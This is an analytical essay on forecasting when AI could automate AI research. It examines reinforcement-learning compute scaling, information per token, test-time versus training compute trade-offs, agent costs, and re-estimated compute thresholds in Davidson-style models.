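You's argument has gaps that he acknowledges. Developers could run out of suitable problems well before they run out of chips. Progress could also continue at the old pace after compute growth slows, if most of the improvement so far came from better data and algorithms rather than extra compute. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributed to o3.

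### After o3

The first sign of convergence came in July 2025, two months after You's article, when xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart that, as Ord reads it, shows about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. That is earlier than any row of the first table, but the chart is a marketing graphic and covers only one company. If its bars represent chip time, reinforcement learning probably used substantially fewer FLOP than pre-training, for the same reason that R1-Zero's FLOP are hard to estimate.

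Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on scaling post-training (everything after pre-training, including reasoning training) on a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training to stay on the trend of earlier GPT models.

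You's ceiling still holds, since one stage of training can't use more compute than the whole. But a developer can approach it by enlarging the reasoning stage and shrinking the base model. GPT-5 also shows why total training compute had become a worse guide to ability. A forecaster who saw only GPT-5's total would have expected a weaker model than GPT-4.5.

By October 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably close. Few figures have been published since then. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say that larger amounts of reinforcement learning are producing major gains in capability and that the leading companies intend to add more. The only specific disclosure from 2026 is about Composer 1.5, a model from the coding-tool company Cursor. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026),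 Cursor increased reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model and used more compute for it than had gone into pre-training that base.

Digital Applied is a weak, second-hand source, and a single coding model can't support its headline about frontier developers in general. The ratio also depends on the size of the base model. A company that starts from a modest one can use more compute for reinforcement learning than went into the base model, even if the run would be small by OpenAI's standards.

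There seems to be no public estimate, in FLOP, of the reinforcement learning compute behind o1, o3, GPT-5 or the leading models that followed. The tenfold step from o1 to o3 is a ratio between two unknown quantities. You's prediction of convergence has held up fairly well in direction, but without such estimates nobody can check the predicted slowdown in growth to about 4x a year, which matters most for forecasts.

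### Information per token

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord argues that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently even when the total amount is small. His argument starts from how much a model can learn from each token it processes.

In pre-training, the model predicts a token and is then given the correct one. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, which is the most the model could learn from a single prediction. Much of the text is predictable to a model already trained on trillions of tokens, so Ord estimates that it learns about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

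In reinforcement learning on a task with a right answer, the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns only whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This limit is highest, at 1 bit, when the success rate p is one half. It falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. Ord estimates that reasoning models of o1's generation wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, which gives under 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, which lowers the limit per token another hundredfold. Overall, he puts the loss of information compared with pre-training at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

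This matters for automated research because the tasks are long. An agent that spends weeks on a project and then receives a single reward would learn almost nothing per FLOP. An earlier Epoch AI article concluded that slow feedback from experiments would keep reasoning models from automating all of AI research within the next few years.

Ord calls his numbers upper bounds. Graded rewards could carry more than one bit, and some bits are more useful than others. For example, knowing whether a proof works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a forum comment.

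R1-Zero suggests that this last caveat is large. Even assuming Erdil's oversized batch, the model made only about 500 million attempts during training. At one bit per attempt, that is about a hundred-thousandth of the information available to DeepSeek-V3 in pre-training, at 3 bits per token. Yet *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark rose from about 55% to 90% during the run. So the number of bits predicts very little about how much the trained skill will improve.

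Ord guesses that reinforcement learning deepens the skills developers choose to train and does little for the rest, whereas pre-training improved thousands of skills that nobody had targeted. If he is right, a gain on mathematics and programming problems from reinforcement learning is weaker evidence that a model can choose experiments well than an equal gain from pre-training would have been in 2022. That would be another reason to revise coding forecasts more than forecasts of full automation.

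### The slope of the scaling curves

Ord's other argument uses OpenAI's results directly. The o1 announcement charts AIME scores against training compute and against the compute used per answer, with compute on a logarithmic scale covering about a factor of 100 in each chart. Over that range, scores rose from about 20% to 80% with more compute per answer, but only from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning compute. The second slope is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes about twice as many orders of magnitude. Ord concludes that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute does about as much as 100 times more compute per answer.

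The o3 launch chart fits this reading, since the score rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased by four orders of magnitude. The token counts also fit, since o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. Ord finds the same threefold difference between o3 and GPT-5 on two other benchmarks, which would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. OpenAI hasn't said that it made such an increase, so the GPT-5 comparison doesn't test his rule.

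Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pre-training. Earlier work by Jones (2021) and by Epoch AI suggests that using 1,000 times as much compute per answer improves performance about as much as a 100-fold increase in training compute, which is the size of the jump from one GPT generation to the next. By Ord's rule, reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to produce the same gain. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, and he calculates that a millionfold increase in its training compute would require replacing each chip with five data centres of the present size and using five years of the world's electricity.

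A millionfold increase is six tenfold steps. If all six together are worth 100 times the pre-training compute, each is worth about 2.2 times, the sixth root of 100. Combined with the cost table, this explains why early gains in reasoning took little extra compute. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute increases total compute by only 9%, which is well worth it for a factor of 2.2. Going from 10% to parity multiplies the total by 1.8 for the same gain, which is barely worthwhile. The next tenfold step multiplies it by 5.5, so using the extra compute for pre-training would do more, provided there were enough text to train on.

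The exchange rate rests on a series of rough estimates, and Denain of Epoch AI objects to the first. OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes of the o1 charts, and Ord read the slopes from a few points. Slopes also change with the algorithm. Denain cites results from Khatri and colleagues in which performance improves more than twice as fast per order of magnitude of compute with a newer recipe as with the one DeepSeek introduced. He adds that OpenAI had little reason to optimise reinforcement learning while it was such a small expense, and that much of the later effort went into new subjects rather than further gains in mathematics.

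If the slope doubles, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves performance as much as a tenfold increase in thinking length, or about 4.6 times the pre-training compute. Scaling reinforcement learning then stays efficient until it uses roughly as much compute as pre-training. At that point, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5 for a gain equivalent to 4.6 times the pre-training compute. Better algorithms therefore delay the point at which scaling stops being efficient, but doubling the slope isn't enough to remove it.

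### What controlled experiments add

The comparison that Denain cites comes from the most systematic public study of the question. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning runs, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They held the model and the problems fixed, which outsiders can't do with OpenAI's releases, and fitted each run with

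R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after training compute C, and R₀ is its share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises.

The fitted curves predicted well. The longest run took 100,000 chip-hours, and a curve the researchers fitted to its first half closely matched the second half. That run used about as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, but its chips were newer.

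If gains follow a curve of this shape, extending a straight line from o1 through o3 could overestimate later progress. With B at about 2, a value the study reports for its best recipe, a run reaches 90% of its possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. After that, more compute of the same kind adds almost nothing. OpenAI's charts may look straight because they show only the middle of such a curve, as Ord also assumes.

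The ceiling can change, however. In one comparison, calculating one step of the network at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, with a margin of error of 0.02. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the final level. A larger base model helped even more, as it had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

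This last result matters most for the compute requirement. It suggests that reinforcement learning multiplies the capabilities gained in pre-training but can't replace pre-training indefinitely. The bigger model learned much more efficiently, which would be hard to explain if o1 and o3 proved that pre-training no longer matters.

The study also found practical ways to avoid part of Ord's information problem. When every attempt at a question succeeds, or every attempt fails, the group's scores are identical and the model learns nothing. The best recipe drops such questions from the calculation and permanently removes any question that the model solves at least 90% of the time. This keeps training closer to the difficulty at which each attempt is most informative. These changes don't help with attempts that run to a million tokens. The experiments also covered only short, checkable problems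 in mathematics and some in programming.

### Reasoning traces as training data

Developers keep the successful chains of thought, known as reasoning traces, from reinforcement learning runs and train later models on them. Ord's accounts count only the benefit to the model being trained. As the earlier Epoch AI article explains, once an answer has been verified, the trace that led to it can serve as a worked example. Even models that don't reason at length can benefit from this training. The article suggests that xAI trained the non-reasoning version of Grok 3 this way, because that version did well on AIME.

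Training on a trace also changes how much information the model gets from each solution. The model learns to predict every token, as in pre-training, instead of receiving one verdict after 10,000 tokens. Text written by a similar model is fairly predictable, so each token probably provides less information than a token of ordinary text, but a trace contains thousands of them.

Later models can learn to reason with far less compute by training on the outputs of earlier reasoning models. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on about 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning traces, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 billion tokens. Two passes over them would take roughly a thousandth of the pre-training compute. According to You's Epoch AI article, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under 1e20 FLOP of reinforcement learning, less than 0.01% of its pre-training compute, and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra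 used about 1e23 FLOP, less than 1%. Both models scored well, but Microsoft had first trained its model on data from o3-mini, and Nvidia had first trained its model on data from R1.

These small figures leave out the compute someone else had already used to produce the traces, so they don't show that reasoning takes little compute to discover. They do show that a developer can reuse the results of earlier training, so the compute behind successive models accumulates, which Ord's per-model comparison misses. R1 may be an example. DeepSeek prepared its base model with examples that included cleaned-up R1-Zero outputs, and R1's reinforcement learning run then took 41,000 chip-hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero's. The two runs had somewhat different aims, so the comparison is only suggestive.

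Reuse can't supply traces for tasks that no model has yet completed. For a research project lasting weeks, a developer would still need some successful attempts to begin with, and by Ord's argument those would take a great deal of compute to produce.

### Extending the line from o1 and o3

Suppose a forecaster concludes from o1 and o3 that automated AI research needs six more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute. At one increase every four months, that would take two years. If o3 used 6e24 FLOP and You is right, the fast growth ends after six months, when about one and a half of the six increases are complete. The remaining four and a half would take more than seven years at 4x a year. Both timelines assume the same compute requirement and differ only in how fast the supply grows.

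Ord's exchange rate instead changes the value of each step. The jump from o1 to o3 would count as about 2.2 times the training compute, which saves eight months at the growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year used in the earlier section. Counting the jump as a full factor of ten would save two years, and using Denain's steeper slope would save about 16 months. By any of these estimates, the first reasoning gain was larger than the one that followed it, and developers could manage the increase in compute behind it only while reinforcement learning was a negligible part of their budgets.

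Reuse of traces is a reason to lower the estimated compute requirement, but mainly for a developer who follows others. The first system to automate AI research would need all the compute used for its own training and some share of the compute used to produce the traces it learned from. A published estimate that counts only the final run will be too low by that share, which public data does not currently allow anyone to estimate.

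## Whether test-time compute can replace training compute

A developer who can't afford a larger training run can sometimes reach the same performance by letting a smaller model work longer on each task. If this always worked, published compute requirements would mean little, because the developer could make up for almost any shortfall in training compute by running the model longer. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, published more than a year before o1, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) expected this approach to save about one order of magnitude of training compute for most language tasks. Later evidence hasn't changed that figure very much.

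### Curves of equal performance

Villalobos and Atkinson plotted training compute against compute per answer, both on logarithmic scales. Each curve joins the combinations that reach the same level of performance. Along the middle of a curve, a developer can use less of one kind of compute by using more of the other. With AlphaCode, a program-writing model from DeepMind, cutting training compute tenfold required about 30 times as much compute per answer for the same performance.

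Outside that middle range, the curve straightens into the two arms of an L. Along one arm, training compute is already close to the minimum for that level of performance, and reducing it slightly further takes an enormous amount of compute per answer. Along the other, compute per answer is already about as low as it can go, and more training barely reduces it.

A formula from Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, shows how the first arm arises. It predicts L, a measure of failure that falls as a model becomes more likely to get at least one right answer in k attempts:

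L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + G ÷ k^γ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The researchers fit the other letters to data. Extra attempts shrink only the last term, so the sum cannot fall below the two training terms. Suppose, for illustration, that γ is one half and that reaching a target score requires the last three terms to add up to at most 1. A model whose training terms total 0.6 has 0.4 left for the attempts term. A weaker model at 0.8 has 0.2 left and needs four times as many attempts as the first. A model at 0.9 needs 16 times as many as the first, one at 0.99 needs 1,600 times as many, and at 1 no number of attempts is enough.

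Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to models with fewer than a billion parameters, so it illustrates the shape of the curve but gives little evidence of where the curve bends for a frontier model. Villalobos and Atkinson tried to locate the bend for different kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Training compute saved | Extra compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts or very particular skills | About 10x | 10x to 100x |
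| Tasks with steps of reasoning, or that split into easier parts | About 100x | 100x to 1,000x |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap attempts | 1,000x to 10,000x | 100,000x to 1,000,000x |

Test-time compute can replace much more training compute when answers are easy to check, because a model can keep guessing until one passes. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its attempts, extra test-time compute could replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in the last row because they had extended a fitted curve over twice the range of the data.

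AI research includes both kinds of work. The last row probably applies to some of the coding but to very little of the work of choosing experiments, where each check uses chips that could otherwise train or run models.

Developers can combine techniques, but many work in the same way, so Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save at most two or three orders of magnitude of training compute unless answers were easy to check. They had no usable measurement for chain of thought, because in 2023 developers mostly either used it or didn't, without varying its length. With o1, developers could adjust the length, and researchers could start to measure its effect.

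### Small models with more time against large ones

One of the most direct tests appeared a month before o1. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared a Google model with one about 14 times larger on high-school competition mathematics. They trained the smaller model to revise its own answers, or searched through its solutions with a second model that scored each step. Both models had the same total FLOP for training and use. The smaller model with more test-time compute often did better on easy and intermediate questions. On the hardest questions, the extra compute helped very little and the larger model did better. Snell and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of compute "may not be 1-to-1 exchangeable".

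The result also depends on how much people use the model. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and running takes about 2. A model 14 times larger multiplies both costs by 14. If the smaller model gets the whole difference to use while it runs, the number of tokens it can write for each token from the larger model is

14 + 39 × (training tokens ÷ tokens the larger model writes in use)

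If the larger model writes only 1% as many tokens in use as it saw in training, the smaller one can write about 3,900 times as many tokens as the larger one. If the larger model writes 100 times as many as it saw in training, that multiple falls to a little over 14. A large automated research workforce would write an enormous number of tokens, so it resembles the second case, in which Snell and colleagues found that pre-training worked better for harder questions.

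Some later results seem to favour small models much more. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on 500 mathematics problems, and a model with 7 billion beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The best search method depended heavily on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty likewise found in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) that no single method was best across eight open models, although the best attainable score kept rising with test-time compute. Mathematics problems with short, definite answers suit this kind of search far better than research projects do.

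*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a project for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, provides evidence from a wider range of models. It sorted public benchmark runs by estimated training compute and by the number of tokens the models wrote, and the results traced rough L shapes. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 1e23 to 1e24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens to match models trained with 1e24 to 1e25. On GPQA Diamond, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while the models with more training compute needed about 111,000. The post gives this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

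Token counts are an imperfect measure of compute here, because a model with less training is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. If developers follow the standard rule for efficient training and increase model size with the square root of training compute, a model with a tenth of the training compute is about a third of the size. Generating 14 times as many tokens then takes about 4.5 times the compute. Real models don't always follow this rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters for each token. At that ratio, generating 14 times as many tokens takes ten times the compute.

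The curves also mix models of different ages. If the group with less training compute contains newer models, better algorithms will make longer thinking look like a stronger substitute for training compute than it is. The two gpt-oss models mostly avoid this problem because OpenAI released them together. The larger one scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens, but the smaller model gained more on one test of tool use. The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the harder benchmarks, which agrees with what Snell and colleagues found in 2024.

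### When more tokens stop helping

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic up to 30 million tokens per attempt. The researchers worked mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and when the working text grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier part.

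The researchers raised the usual budgets by very different factors, so the last column puts the gains on a common scale, assuming that each tenfold increase in budget adds the same number of points.

| Benchmark | Usual budget → new budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
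| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | About 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | About 0.1 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and its margin of error is nearly as large as the gain. The TerminalBench rate is extrapolated from a small budget increase. The contrast between the two programming benchmarks still matters for automated research, since both resemble AI developers' daily work. Scores on one were still climbing at 10 million tokens, while nearly doubling an already large budget barely raised scores on the other.

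How the attempts ended may help explain the difference. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct, about 31% of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro still failed. Nearly all of these failed because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, and only 0.3% of all attempts used up the budget. On TerminalBench, 13% of attempts used it up. More tokens can help when a model runs out of budget, but they do little when it keeps returning to the same wrong answer.

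Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submissions raised scores by 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they weren't. An automated researcher would usually have to run an experiment to get such feedback, so counting only its tokens would leave out the compute used by its experiments.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared successive generations of models. Newer models solved tasks that older ones had not reliably solved at any budget tested, and on most benchmarks they were more consistent. Token use fell less regularly. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier than most of the later ones. Because the study didn't vary training compute, it can't show how much test-time compute would replace a given amount of training compute. But it does show that longer thinking by the older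 models didn't make up for whatever the developers had improved in the newer ones.

How far inference compute can replace training compute therefore matters more to a forecaster than the rate of exchange. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, suggests that a model trained with 1e24 FLOP might use 10,000 times as much inference compute to perform like one trained with 1e27 FLOP. The implied rate is close to what Villalobos and Atkinson found, but the training compute saved is a factor of 1,000, at the upper end of what they thought combinations of techniques could reach on ordinary tasks. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that the exchange would extend that far, because every group of models in the data reached a plateau. Ord acknowledges the plateaus but expects developers to push them back.

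### How many researchers the hardware can run

Even where longer thinking can replace training, it reduces the number of copies of a model that can run at once, and automated research needs many. Suppose the computers used to train a model can afterwards run 100,000 copies of it as researchers. If a new method reaches the same ability with a tenth of the training compute, but each copy has to write ten times as many tokens, the same computers can run only 10,000 copies.

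Whether the company has saved anything depends on how many researchers it needs. In the table, the original computers count as one unit of hardware, and the company is assumed to train the model first and then run it on the same machines.

| Copies needed at once | Hardware with the full training run | Hardware with a tenth of the training and ten times the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
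| 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 10 |

For a team of 1,000 researchers, the hardware requirement falls tenfold. For 10,000, the company needs as many computers as before, even though the training requirement still falls tenfold. For 100,000, the full training run is the better choice. If the smaller model's tokens took a third as much compute, the original computers could run 30,000 copies, so the break-even point would rise to 30,000 researchers.

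How much this matters depends on the forecaster's estimate of training compute. Davidson expected ten trillion copies at 1e36 FLOP, and dividing that number by ten or even a thousand changes nothing. But the number of copies falls in proportion to the size of the training run. Computers that can carry out a run of 1e28 FLOP in 100 days can run only about 100,000 copies if each uses 1e16 FLOP a second, Cotra's central figure. Forecasters who lowered their estimates of training compute the most therefore have the most reason to account for the compute needed to run each copy.

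Longer thinking may slow AI workers down instead of reducing their number. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI systems could work at 10 to 100 times human speed. If they had to think 100 times as long to reach the necessary ability, they would work at human speed at best. Extra chips could run more copies, but a chain of thought is hard to split among chips when each step depends on the last.

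A company that knows it will need a large workforce can plan for it. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a company using 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for running the model. If ten times the training allows a tenth of the running compute, the company can switch to 10 and 10 and get the same performance for a total of 20 units instead of 101. More generally, if β orders of magnitude of training compute replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute, the cheapest plan gives training a share of

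α ÷ (α + β)

If a tenfold increase in inference compute could replace a tenfold increase in training compute, training would get half of the total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's longer thinking was less effective than that, since using 10 to 20 times the tokens was worth only about three times the training compute. At that rate, training would get about 70% of the total. Heavy use is therefore a reason to train a model well beyond the minimum, which reverses some of the apparent reduction in training compute from reasoning.

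The company can also change the kind of model it trains. Roberts and colleagues found that, for fixed training and inference budgets, it is best to train a much smaller model on far more data than the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The smaller model can make more attempts with the same inference compute, so the number of copies rises while the training requirement stays the same. However, their measure counts a success if any attempt is right, which assumes that someone can pick out the right one.

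Another Epoch AI article models total output as proportional to I × T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute and c is probably around 1. If c is 1, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs ten times as much inference compute to produce the same output, as in the copies example. The relation holds only over a limited range. Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE, a later economic model of automation, both include a similar trade-off term.

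### From a first demonstration to an affordable workforce

The first AI system able to do a researcher's job might cost more than the researcher. Ord thinks there could be a period like this if developers reach human-level ability through longer thinking, and that it would soften the immediate effect on the economy. AI companies could still see effects internally, since Villalobos and Atkinson suggested in 2023 that they might use expensive, amplified models on their own research before they could offer them to the public. A few copies working on the most valuable problems could matter a great deal, for instance if they found a way to make the next copies cheaper.

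Forecasters therefore need to specify whether their date is for a first success at any price or for a workforce that a company can afford. The AI Futures Project, for example, includes a cost condition in its definition of Automated Coder.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord estimated how the cost of AI agents compares with that of human software engineers. He used a chart from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task AI agents can complete, and divided the cost of each task by the time a person would need for it. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. At their cheapest points, OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour and xAI's Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour.

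Each model was cheapest per hour well before it reached the limit of its ability. Grok 4 cost about $13 an hour where its progress began to level off, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of 1.5 hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If failures are obvious and each new attempt has the same chance of success, each success at o3's limit costs about $1,050, compared with $180 for the engineer.

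Part of any rise in cost reflects longer tasks, which also cost more when people do them. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. The longer task cost about 25 times as much with GPT-5, compared with 2.7 times as much with a human engineer. Task length therefore accounts for a factor of 2.7, and the remaining factor of nine is a loss of efficiency as the model approached its limit.

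Ord found that models with longer time horizons tended weakly to have higher hourly costs. He concluded that the costs of the leading agents were probably rising exponentially, even per hour of human work. The evidence is moderate at best, as he says. The chart covered only some models, and METR seems to have estimated some of the OpenAI prices from those of o1, so the true figures could be several times lower. Some agents also gave their answers only at the end of a run, which makes them look less capable at small budgets than they were.

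### How long the high price lasts

In Epoch AI's reply of February 2026, Denain points out that every model in Ord's chart was among the best available when it came out. The chart therefore can't show how the price of an ability changes after it first appears. Denain estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls roughly 5x to 10x a year, and gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

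Besides distillation and better chips, he mentions teaching models to think more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. But he expects that models below some size can't be good general agents, however much they learn from larger ones. The decline might slow as models approach that size.

Ord's own figures partly support Denain. GPT-5 cost at most $120 an hour on tasks of up to two hours, while o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. OpenAI released GPT-5 four months after o3, so the price of doing tasks of about this length fell by about a factor of three in that time, if the price estimates for both models are off by similar amounts.

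Ord and Denain are mostly describing different things. The best system of each year can become more expensive relative to human workers while every ability it introduces soon becomes cheap. For a forecast, the result is a delay between the first success and the affordable workforce, and its length depends on the size of the initial gap:

delay in years = log(initial cost ÷ affordable cost) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

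Denain's range gives a delay of 1 to 1.4 years if the first automated researcher costs ten times too much, and 2 to 2.9 years if it costs 100 times too much. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that the cost of running a standard collection of benchmarks at a given score falls much faster, by a median of 73x a year. At that rate, a 100-fold reduction would take about 13 months, but the estimates vary widely with the choice of models, partly because o1 was so expensive to run.

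Falling prices overstate how quickly a company can run more copies on the computers it already has, because only part of the fall comes from better algorithms. *The Price of Progress* attributed 3x a year of the fall to algorithms. At that rate, a company with fixed hardware would need about two years to get back from 10,000 copies to 100,000. Few companies keep their hardware fixed, though. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, getting back to 100,000 copies would take about 18 months.

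A delay of one to three years is small compared with the uncertainty about how much training compute is required, which spans several orders of magnitude, but it is large for anyone who expects automated research within a few years.

### Using long thinking to train the next model

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord separates two uses of test-time compute that affect a forecast in opposite ways. In deployment, every copy of the model needs extra compute for long reasoning on each task. During training, the developer runs a model with long reasoning, keeps the good results and trains another model to produce them with less reasoning, so the compute for long reasoning is needed only once.

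In the copies example, suppose the company uses as much compute as the original full training run to produce long solutions and train on them. If the new model reaches the same ability without the extra tokens, total training compute is a little over the original figure, and the computers can run 100,000 copies again. The company has moved the compute for longer thinking back into training. A forecaster who had lowered the training requirement because of longer thinking would have to raise it again.

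Ord models the repetition of this process on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It began with an untrained network. DeepMind strengthened the network's play with a search through possible moves, had the strengthened version play 25,000 games against itself, and trained the network to predict the moves the search chose and the games' results. The improved network then guided a better search, and the cycle repeated. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

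After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Training had therefore produced a network that could play at a professional level without search, but the much higher rating still required heavy computation on every move. If language models behaved the same way, developers could train them to match earlier performance with little computation per answer, but the best performance would still require long reasoning.

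Every game of Go also ends with a definite winner, while most research has no such clear result. Ord warns that with language models the process may stall after a few rounds, or work only in mathematics and coding. As of October 2025, he had not seen a company get repeated cycles to work. Ruiloba Portilla, writing in August 2026, argues that smaller models and cheaper inference have met the preconditions for such a loop, but found no direct evidence of one in public data.

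## Compute-threshold models re-estimated after o1

Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE each contain a single figure for the training compute at which AI could do every task, so changes to it are easy to track. In 2025, after o1's release, John Crox published an update of Davidson's model that lowered this figure from 1e36 to 2e32 effective FLOP, a cut of nearly four orders of magnitude. Epoch AI launched GATE in March of the same year with a default of about 3e36, taken from Cotra's 2020 report.

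Crox's re-estimate is the clearest published reduction in the compute threshold. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it a "thorough report card" in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his February 2026 review of Cotra's forecast. Crox's inputs suggest that something other than o1 led to the reduction, although o1 was one of his two main example systems.

### Two changes and four dates

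Crox first replaced the growth rates. On the original settings, effective compute grew about 2.5x a year. Epoch AI's measurements implied about 12x, because the largest training runs were using 4x to 5x more physical compute each year and algorithms were becoming about 3x as efficient. He then lowered the requirement. Running the model with each change separately gave these dates for full automation of the economy:

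| Growth of effective compute | Requirement (effective FLOP) | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1e36 | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's figures | 1e36 | Late 2034 |
| Original | 2e32 | 2032 |
| Epoch AI's figures | 2e32 | Late 2028 |

The starting date of 2040 is the one Crox gives for the original model, a little earlier than the 2043 median of Davidson's simulations.

The effects of faster growth and a lower compute requirement overlap, because faster growth saves less time when less compute is needed. Faster growth alone brings the date forward by five or six years, but by only three or four if the requirement has already been lowered. The lower requirement alone brings it forward by about eight years, or six if the faster growth is already included. Crox attributes about half of the total to growth, but growth's share is closer to two-fifths when averaged over the two orders in which the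 changes can be applied.

His headline date of about 2030 is later than the date in the last row. It is the mean of three scenarios he worked out in a spreadsheet, and in two of them growth slows as training runs become too expensive.

### From a judged share to a requirement

Davidson started with a compute requirement for full automation, derived from Cotra's, and subtracted the effective FLOP gap to estimate where automation would begin. In his central estimates, automating 1% of tasks would take 1e30 effective FLOP. Crox instead worked upwards from models that already existed.

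He first estimated the effective compute of those models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, he multiplied the parameters by the training tokens and by six, which gave about 3e25 FLOP. He then adjusted for software progress since 2022, at 3x a year, which raised the estimate to 5e26. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts, so he estimated the sizes of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their prices. That gave about 1e27 for o1 and 5e26 for Claude.

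Crox then estimated that such models could automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, with 2.5% as his central figure. He admits that this is hard to ground in data. His best evidence is RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, on which o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as human researchers who had worked for four hours, although people improved much more when they had longer. He also cites interviews in which AI researchers told Epoch AI that software engineering, rather than work such as forming hypotheses, would drive automation in the short term.

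Salaries provide another check, since the model weights tasks by economic value. If a researcher earns $500,000 a year, automating 1% of the work should be worth roughly $500 a month, and Crox suspects researchers would pay more than that. By the same arithmetic, automating 2.5% is worth about $1,000 a month.

The last input is the effective FLOP gap. Crox kept Davidson's central estimate of six orders of magnitude from 1% to 100%, with two of them between 1% and 20%. The requirement is then

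requirement = effective compute of the model × 10^(orders of magnitude remaining)

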